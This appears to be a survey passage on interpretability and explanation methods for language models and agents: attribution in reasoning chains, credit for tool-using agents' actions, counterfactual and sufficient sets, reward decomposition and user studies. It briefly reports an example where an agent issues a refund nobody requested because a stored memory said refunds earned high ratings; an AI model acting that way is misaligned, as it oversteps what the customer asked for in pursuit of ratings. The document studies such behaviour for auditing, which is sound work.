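A language model writes one token at a time, but a later word can influence an earlier one. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

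The words in the middle of that line therefore depend partly on a word that comes after them. Attributing one of their logits to the preceding text could highlight "grab it", which set the rhyme, but not "rabbit", which the model had not yet written. Finding the planned word requires looking at the model's internal activations, as in Sokoban.

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and much of what determines the answer is in that text. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses resampling to measure how much individual sentences influence the answer. The model writes the rest of its reasoning many times, sometimes with a chosen sentence in place and sometimes with a different one, and the sentence's influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers.

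In two models, sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than sentences that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. Suppose a model has to add the numbers from 1 to 100. It writes "I can pair the first number with the last", later works out that 50 × 101 = 5,050, and gives that as its answer. Without the sentence about pairs, it might start adding the numbers one by one and make a mistake. Resampling the multiplication sentence would almost certainly produce 5,050 again and leave the answer unchanged.

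An attribution of the last token would give nearly the opposite result. The model can copy its answer from the multiplication, so most of the credit would go there and very little to the idea of pairing. Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The attribution shows which text the model used to write the answer, and resampling shows where its reasoning could have led to a different answer. A low resampling score doesn't mean the model ignored a sentence.

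Walker and Ewetz's method falls between these two approaches and traces credit back through the text the model has written. Suppose 0.9 of the credit for the final answer goes to an intermediate sentence and 0.1 goes directly to fact A in the prompt. Of the credit for the intermediate sentence, 0.2 goes to fact A and 0.8 to fact B. Counting only direct influence gives fact B nothing. Tracing the credit back gives fact A 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and fact B 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For longer texts, the method stores the direct credits in a matrix A and calculates the totals as A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Walker and Ewetz describe this as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not as a direct account of the network's computation. The method also treats the written reasoning as fixed, so it can't show whether a different intermediate sentence would have led to a different answer.

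### Actions of tool-using agents

Agents built on language models can send emails, issue refunds or cancel bookings. Dozens of steps may come before such an action, including user messages, retrieved memories and results from other software. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes an action to these steps. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed delivery and the agent issues a refund nobody requested, because of a stored memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings.

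Their method reveals the history to the model one step at a time and records how likely the model is to produce the action. If ψᵢ is the logarithm of the action's probability after step i, the credit for that step is

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the probability of the refund is 2% after the customer's message, 40% after the memory and 50% after a delivery report. The memory's credit is log(0.40 / 0.02) ≈ 3.0 and the report's is log(0.50 / 0.40) ≈ 0.2. These credits depend on the order of events, so if two memories contain the same information, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit. Shapley values would avoid this by averaging over different orders, but they would require much more computation.

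Within an important step, the method scores each sentence by adding two quantities. One, called the drop, is how much the action's log probability falls when the sentence is removed. The other, called the hold, compares the log probability given only that sentence with the log probability given the full text. Writing x for the full text up to that step and s for the sentence, the total is

[log p(a | x) − log p(a | x without s)] + [log p(a | s) − log p(a | x)] = log p(a | s) − log p(a | x without s).

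The agent acted on the full text, but the probability of the action given the full text cancels out of the score. The score compares two artificial situations, one where the agent is given only the sentence and one where it is given only the rest of the text.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight histories they designed, all from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the action, and only sentences marked by all five counted as correct. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time. These are 15 and 13 cases out of 16, so the difference could easily be chance. The test also measures agreement with human judgement, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

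The method explains the probability of the action taken, without comparing it to an alternative. A step that makes the agent more likely to act at all gets credit even if it doesn't favour a refund over an apology. An action can also contain several decisions. For example, an agent may decide to cancel a booking because of a company policy and copy the booking number from the customer's message. A single score for the whole action mixes the influences on these two decisions.

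Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* by asking a specific question about each action. Their benchmark, A³Bench, contains 1,396 questions about agents' actions in simulated tasks. Each question has one correct source in the history, usually connected to the action by several intermediate steps. An AI model proposed the answers and human reviewers checked them. The reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was also plausible, then settled those cases by discussion.

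Their own system uses three small models, none of which is the one that acted. For each question, it describes an alternative action that leaves out the part being asked about, such as going ahead without committing to a particular booking number. It then calculates the gradient of the difference between the logits for the real action and the alternative, and gives more weight to text related to the question. When the three models identify different sources, another language model chooses among their top candidates. The table compares how often the system and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate general-purpose model in the test, but newer versions have since replaced it.

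| Question about the action | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed it? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did a detail in it come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The overall lead is small because large differences in both directions partly cancel out. On questions about details, the system mostly erred by choosing a later mention of the information instead of the step where it first appeared. The gradient shows that the text matters to the decision, but not which copy came first.

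The contrast with an alternative action makes this closer to a decision-level explanation than Qian and colleagues' method. But the correct answers in A³Bench describe the visible record, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from what happened inside the model that acted. In one of their comparisons, gradients from small models that often chose different actions identified the right source more reliably than gradients from the acting model itself. A high score on the benchmark therefore can't show that an explanation is faithful to the acting model. If the rules require an agent to get confirmation before cancelling a booking, the benchmark's correct answer can list that rule as the source of a cancellation even if the agent would have done the same without it. Testing whether the rule made a difference would require deleting it and running the agent again.

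## Explanations aimed at the decision, and how they are tested

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) also bases its explanations on deleting an input and running the system again. It explains a decision by naming inputs whose change would have changed the decision, whereas the common alternative is to give each input an importance weight. Three small examples in the paper show that such weights can be correct for a score and still misrepresent the decision.

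### What importance weights leave out

The examples involve a system with three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The system computes a score and answers yes if the score is at least 1. In the first example the score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁A₃ + 10·A₂A₃.

When all three features are present, the score is 22 and the answer is yes. Shapley values split the credit for each product of two features in the score equally between them, so A₁ gets 1 + 5 = 6, A₂ also gets 6, and A₃ gets 5 + 5 = 10.

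A₃ has the largest weight, but it can never change the answer. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the score is at least 1 without A₃. If both are absent, the score is 0 with or without A₃.

An obvious remedy is to compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The weights are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly gives A₃ nothing. But two other scores with the same threshold produce exactly the same decision weights. One is simply A₁A₂. The other is

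A₁ + A₂ − 2·A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3·A₁A₂A₃.

With all three features present, this last score is 1. Removing any one of them, including A₃, lowers it to 0 and changes the answer. A₃ still gets a weight of zero because its effects cancel out. Adding A₃ turns a no into a yes in two of the six possible orders of adding the features, and a yes into a no in two others.

Someone who knew only the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 could not tell whether removing A₁ would change the answer, or whether A₃ mattered. SVERL's credits for behaviour have the same limitation because they are Shapley values of an action's probability.

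### Counterfactual sets and sufficient sets

A *counterfactual set* is a set of inputs that would have changed the decision if all of them had been changed, but not if only some of them had. One decision can have several counterfactual sets of different sizes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues change an input by replacing it with a value chosen in advance, such as zero or the average. A *sufficient set* is a smallest set of inputs that, when held fixed, keeps the decision the same whatever the other inputs are, so no input can be dropped from it.

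For the case in which all three features are present, the sets are as follows:

| Score | Answer is yes when | Counterfactual sets | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁A₃ + 10·A₂A₃ | A₁ or A₂ is present | {A₁, A₂} | {A₁}, {A₂} |
| A₁A₂ | A₁ and A₂ are both present | {A₁}, {A₂} | {A₁, A₂} |
| The longer formula | A₁ is alone, A₂ is alone, or all three are present | {A₁}, {A₂}, {A₃} | {A₁, A₂, A₃} |

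The sets are different for each of the three systems, even though the decision weights are the same. If either feature alone guarantees a yes, getting a no requires removing both, but if a yes requires both features, removing either one is enough.

Every counterfactual set shares at least one input with every sufficient set. If they shared none, one could change the counterfactual set while holding the sufficient set fixed, and the decision would have to both change and stay the same.

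At the three-way junction in *Ms. Pac-Man*, removing either ghost would change the turn, so each ghost is a counterfactual set by itself. The sufficient set contains both ghosts, because the agent turns left when both are present, whether or not the pellet, the fruit and the high game score are there. A counterfactual set shows how to change the turn, while the sufficient set shows when to expect the same turn again. VisionMask trains its masks to find something close to a sufficient set, but it doesn't test the visible area against every possible background.

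### Denied loans

Fernández-Loría and colleagues tried their method on 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a platform where people lend to one another. All the loans ran for three years at 13% interest. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 70% of the loans to estimate the risk of default from 12 features, then simulated a lender that denies any application with an estimated risk above 23%. Lending Club had issued all of these loans, so the denials were hypothetical.

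In four denied applications, the loan amount had the largest Shapley weight for the decision. One of these applicants wanted $28,000, and the denial had six counterfactual sets. An average loan amount would have been enough for approval, as would an average income combined with an average length of credit history. Another applicant had the same most important features but 15 counterfactual sets, and the two shared only one set, the loan amount.

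For the applicant with 15 sets, the researchers also ran a version in which only the loan amount and the income could change. Each got a weight of 0.5, and changing either one was enough for approval. When they made the lender stricter by lowering the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, approval required changing both, but the weights stayed at 0.5 each.

Another test used data from a veterans' organisation choosing which households to ask for donations. The simulated system multiplied two estimates, the probability of a donation and its likely size, and selected the households with the highest products to receive a letter. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative weight in the model of donation size, but this feature appeared in all six counterfactual sets. Weights for either estimate alone would not have explained why the household was selected.

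### Reasons stated as rewards

When a system makes plans, the outcomes it expects may be a more useful explanation than its inputs. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain recommendations in planning problems whose states, actions and rewards are known. A plan's value is a sum over rewarded outcomes, where each term is the outcome's reward multiplied by the expected number of times the plan reaches it. Their explanation lists the fewest terms needed to prove that the recommended action is better than every other. The proof assumes the lowest possible reward for the outcomes left out.

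Suppose a choice of courses is worth 90, with three outcomes contributing 60, 25 and 5, and the lowest possible reward is zero. If the best alternative is worth 50, the 60 alone proves that the choice is better. If the best alternative is worth 80, the proof needs both the 60 and the 25, which total 85. Explanations therefore get longer as the margin over the best alternative shrinks.

Khan and colleagues found this pattern in a course-advising problem based on the records of 14,000 students. Explanations needed only one term in 134 states and two in the other 48. On average, the second-best choice was worth 46% as much as the best in the one-term cases and 81% as much in the two-term cases. In another problem, where a system prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, explanations needed two to six of 19 possible terms.

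The researchers showed explanations to 37 students. The students considered the system's explanations accurate in 76% of 111 cases. They initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of them. Students repeatedly asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they had in mind. A proof that an action is better than all others doesn't show where it is better than a particular alternative, so the researchers extended the system to show the same terms for the student's preferred choice.

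Ten years later, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, started from the comparison. Their agents receive rewards that are already divided into types and learn a separate action value for each type. Since these values add up to the ordinary action value, the difference between two actions also divides exactly by type. The list of differences is a *reward difference explanation*. For a left turn in *Ms. Pac-Man*, it might look like this:

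| Reward type | Q(left) − Q(right) |
|---|---|
| Fruit | +40 |
| Blue ghosts | +25 |
| Dots | +10 |
| Power pills | −3 |
| Collisions | −42 |
| Total | +30 |

A long list can overwhelm a reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it in two steps. They first find the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 45, and fruit and blue ghosts outweigh them with 65. They then find the fewest disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. Without the blue ghosts, fruit would contribute only 40, which collisions alone outweigh. The shortened explanation is that fruit and blue ghosts favour left, and that fruit alone would not have been enough because of the risk of collisions.

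The belief maps of Yau and colleagues divide the same kind of difference by future event. Dividing it by reward type gives less detail but needs far less storage, because it keeps only one value per type for each state-action pair. Neither method shows which parts of the screen led the agent to expect these rewards, but a further step can attribute each difference to the inputs.

The values for the different reward types must also be predicted for the same future. In an earlier learning method called HRA, the value for each type is calculated as if the agent will later pursue only that type. When Juozapaitis and colleagues tried HRA in a small grid game, the agent stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into the wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. While the agent waited, the value for gold still included gold it could go and collect, and the value for treasure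 still included the treasure, so their sum was higher for waiting than for going after either one.

The reward differences correctly explain why this agent chose the wall, because it compared exactly these numbers, but they poorly predict the rewards it went on to collect. The researchers prove that this mismatch disappears in tasks small enough for a table of values if the update for every reward type assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest total value.

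### The nearest change and the region without change

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) combines the smallest change to the state that flips an action with the surrounding region of states in which the action stays the same. The method is for agents that always take the same action in the same state, and for states described by a short list of variables. The distance between two states is the number of steps by which their numerical variables differ, plus one for each categorical variable, such as colour, that differs.

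The search starts at the actual state and moves outwards one step at a time. It continues through states where the agent would still take the original action, which form the *robustness region*, and stops at states where the agent would act differently. The nearest of these are the *minimal counterfactuals*. The method needs only the agent's choice of action in each state it searches, so it uses no scores and no simplified copy of the agent.

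In a simulated taxi game, a fully trained agent picks up a passenger in the top left corner. The region has three states, which differ only in the passenger's destination. If the taxi or the passenger moves one step, the agent drives instead. In another state, the taxi has to drive south to reach the passenger, and the region has 125 states. An agent halfway through training wrongly drives north there, and its region contains only that state.

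A small region can indicate either appropriate precision or a brittle policy. Elashkin and Grumberg treat the three-state region for picking up the passenger as appropriate precision, because the action is useful only when the taxi and passenger are in the same place. In a second game, they treat a two-state region for moving forward as a sign of a brittle policy. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which action is right in the neighbouring states. Region size also differs from the action gap because it counts changes to the input. An agent can prefer picking up the passenger by a wide margin even if one step in any direction changes the best action.

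### Objections and replies

Critics of counterfactual explanations point out that one decision can have many of them, while people often want a single, simple reason. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that the explanations can be ranked and cut to one, and that a single list of feature weights is simpler only because it leaves out how the features work together. In one of their tests, a simulated advertiser used the pages people had liked on Facebook to find users over 50. It selected a 34-year-old because the model gave that user a 42% probability of being over 50, just above the threshold of 41.1%. Removing any one of at least five pages, including those for Paul McCartney and Elvis Presley, would have stopped the advertisement. Many small changes were enough because the margin was less than one percentage point, so a long list of counterfactual explanations can be a sign that the decision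 was close.

To rank the sets, the researchers assign a penalty to changing each feature and look first for changes with low penalties. They favoured well-known pages, for example, because readers are more likely to recognise them. Penalties can also exclude changes that nobody can make. If a system warns a man about his risk of a heart attack, telling him that it would not have warned a woman is useless as advice. But his sex may still have been a cause of the warning, and an explanation that leaves it out is less complete. Anyone who ranks the sets should therefore state the ranking rule.

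Another objection is that the smallest change may create an input that cannot exist, as happens in the loan study. When the term and interest rate are fixed, the loan amount determines the monthly payment. Changing only the loan amount lowers it from $28,000 to the average of about $12,000 but leaves the monthly payment $540 above average. No real application has that combination, so the model's approval of it is weak evidence about real applicants.

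Fernández-Loría and colleagues also tried replacing each feature with the value they would expect for an approved applicant whose other features were the same. The $28,000 loan was then only $123 above the expected amount, while the applicant's income was $32,568 below its expected value. This method produced one counterfactual set, containing only income, instead of the earlier six. But the features used to predict the loan amount included the monthly payment, which nearly determines it, so almost any loan amount would look normal under this method. Like the choice between marginal and conditional hiding, the choice of replacement values can change the explanation.

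For agents, one can limit the search to states the agent can reach. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four methods on 100 decisions of an agent that moves bicycles between five simulated rental stations. One method uses a neural network to generate altered states, and 82% of its results satisfied three basic rules, such as not exceeding a station's capacity. The other three search through sequences of actions in the simulator, and all their results satisfied the rules. After more than half a day of training, the network produced each explanation in under a millisecond, while the searches needed no training but took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation.

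Searching over reachable states can also change which question the explanation answers. One of these searches looks for future actions that would lead the agent to decide differently, and another looks for a different past that would have changed its decision. Neither isolates what in the present state produced the action. The comparison also counted any change of action as a different decision, so sending six bikes instead of five would qualify.

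Trying every set of features is impractical when there are many features, and computing exact Shapley values is impractical for the same reason. Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead use the model's score to pick the most promising changes, then check whether the decision changes. On a laptop, this took a tenth of a second for the 34-year-old Facebook user. Sampled Shapley values took about three seconds per run, and only one page was among the top three in all five runs. The score-guided search can miss some counterfactual sets. STACHE's exact search must visit every state in the region, so for large problems Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops once it has found all the nearest flips, which may leave the region incomplete.

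Sometimes the score itself needs explaining. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that one agent predicted large gains from reward types that could only be negative, such as a penalty for speed. They traced this to small errors from the optimiser that learning amplified. Comparing two actions could have hidden the fault if it affected both equally.

Reward models score a language model's responses during training, and those scores are their intended output. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain in words why one response scored higher than another. Suppose the explanation is that the reward model favours bulleted lists. The test adds a list to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes the list from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

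For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's statements passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The comparison between responses matters here too, because reward models usually learn only from the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the overall level of their scores is as arbitrary as that of a classifier's logits.

### Tests with people

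An explanation can be faithful and still not help anyone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 people without training in computer science. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four objects each turn. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the target and then saw the agent's choice. One group saw no explanations, while the others saw saliency maps, bars showing how much of each type of reward was predicted for each action, or both.

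At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both maps and bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. People who had seen bars, with or without maps, did better than people who had not. The advantage for maps was smaller and not statistically significant. Prediction accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and the researchers found no evidence that any group improved as it saw more explanations.

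The bars also revealed a fault in the agent's values. The agent predicted heavy losses from harming its allies, even for many actions that attacked enemies, although its trained policy appeared never to attack an ally when it had another option. It had learned the values of a policy that sometimes acted at random, so those values reflected mistakes it no longer made. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen the bars. The maps showed which objects affected the height of each bar, but not which objects affected the difference between two actions, which a participant needs to know to predict the agent's choice.

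In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked 133 people to judge three Pac-Man agents from short videos. One agent was trained with the normal rewards, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one got an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Some participants saw five randomly chosen moments from each agent's games. Others saw five varied moments in which the agent's best action had a much higher estimated value than the second best. Half of the participants in each condition also saw saliency maps.

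People who saw the moments with large action gaps were better at describing the agents' strategies and at picking the stronger of two agents. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most comparisons, though it sometimes helped people recognise what information an agent used. The maps traced the value of the chosen action, and neither task involved predicting the agent's next move, so the results don't show whether a faithful explanation of one move would help a person predict the next.

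Earlier prediction tests had mixed results. Huber and colleagues cite two studies in which saliency maps helped people predict an image classifier's answer, but people were still right only about 60% of the time. They also report that saliency maps had no clear advantage in helping people predict the actions of game-playing agents, either in the test by Anderson and colleagues or in one by Iyer and colleagues. In *BXRL* (2026), Rachum, Amitai and colleagues say it is still an open question whether explaining an agent's recurring behaviour helps people make better decisions where safety is at stake.

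### What a decision-level explanation has to supply

Success with users is not proof of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlighting shows. A faithful decision-level explanation has to make claims about the system that someone can test by running it:

| Item | What the explanation states | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rule | How the system turned its scores into an action, including any shortlist or search | Apply the rule to the saved scores and see whether it gives the recorded action |
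| Rival | The option with which the chosen one is compared | Confirm that the system could have taken it, and repeat the comparison for other close options |
| Margin | How far the chosen option led the rival | Compare the lead with the variation between repeated runs and with the explanation's own error |
| Flip and preserve | Counterfactual and sufficient sets | Change the first and vary everything outside the second, running the whole system each time |
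| Horizon | Later actions or events on which the choice depends | Change the expected event or stored plan and see whether the first action changes |
| Chance | The probability of each option and, if known, the random draw | Sample many times to check the probabilities, and replay the draw to check the single choice |

A weaker check of the choice rule tests whether someone can recover the action from the explanation alone. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* finds the action that each part of the screen favours most, takes a vote among the parts within the player's reach, and compares the winner with the agent's real action. But the researchers use their knowledge of the game to decide what counts as within reach, so a good match may come as much from that knowledge as from the attribution.

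The rival determines which causes belong in the explanation. Rachum and colleagues illustrate this with a barn fire. A cigarette thrown into the hay explains why this barn burned and the neighbouring ones did not. Oxygen doesn't explain this, although it was necessary for the fire. The high game score at the junction is like the oxygen in this example. For agents, they propose measuring the preference for one action over another as the difference between the two actions' probabilities. Unlike the log-odds, this difference also changes when a third action becomes more or less likely.

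Sometimes the runner-up has the same effect as the chosen action. The Pac-Man agents in the video study could choose among nine joystick positions, and in many states "left" and "up-left" were equivalent. The gap between their estimated values might be tiny even when turning left was vital. The explanation should then treat equivalent actions as one option and compare it with the best action that would have had a different effect.

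When a system chooses by sampling, a counterfactual set needs a more exact definition. One can hold the random draw fixed and ask what would have changed the choice, or ignore the draw and ask what would have lowered the option's probability below a stated level. Sometimes there is little to explain about a single choice. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. Any one of those plays might be reasonable, and only the frequency is strange, so an explanation has to cover many requests.

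For the three-way junction, a complete explanation could be fairly short. The program takes the corridor with the highest action value and makes no random draw. The value of going left was 0.2 higher than that of going right and 0.5 higher than that of going up. The ghost on the right outweighed the pellet there, and the ghost above outweighed the fruit. Without either ghost, the program would have gone elsewhere, and with both in place it turns left regardless of the pellet, the fruit and the game score. The values assume that the program will also take the highest-valued corridor at later junctions.

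Nine more runs would fully test whether this explanation is right about what flips the turn and what preserves it. Two would remove one ghost each, and seven would cover the remaining combinations of pellet, fruit and game score. A screen with thousands of pixels has too many combinations to test them all, but random samples can limit how often the action might change. If 300 randomly chosen variations all leave the action unchanged, we can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of variations of that kind would change it.
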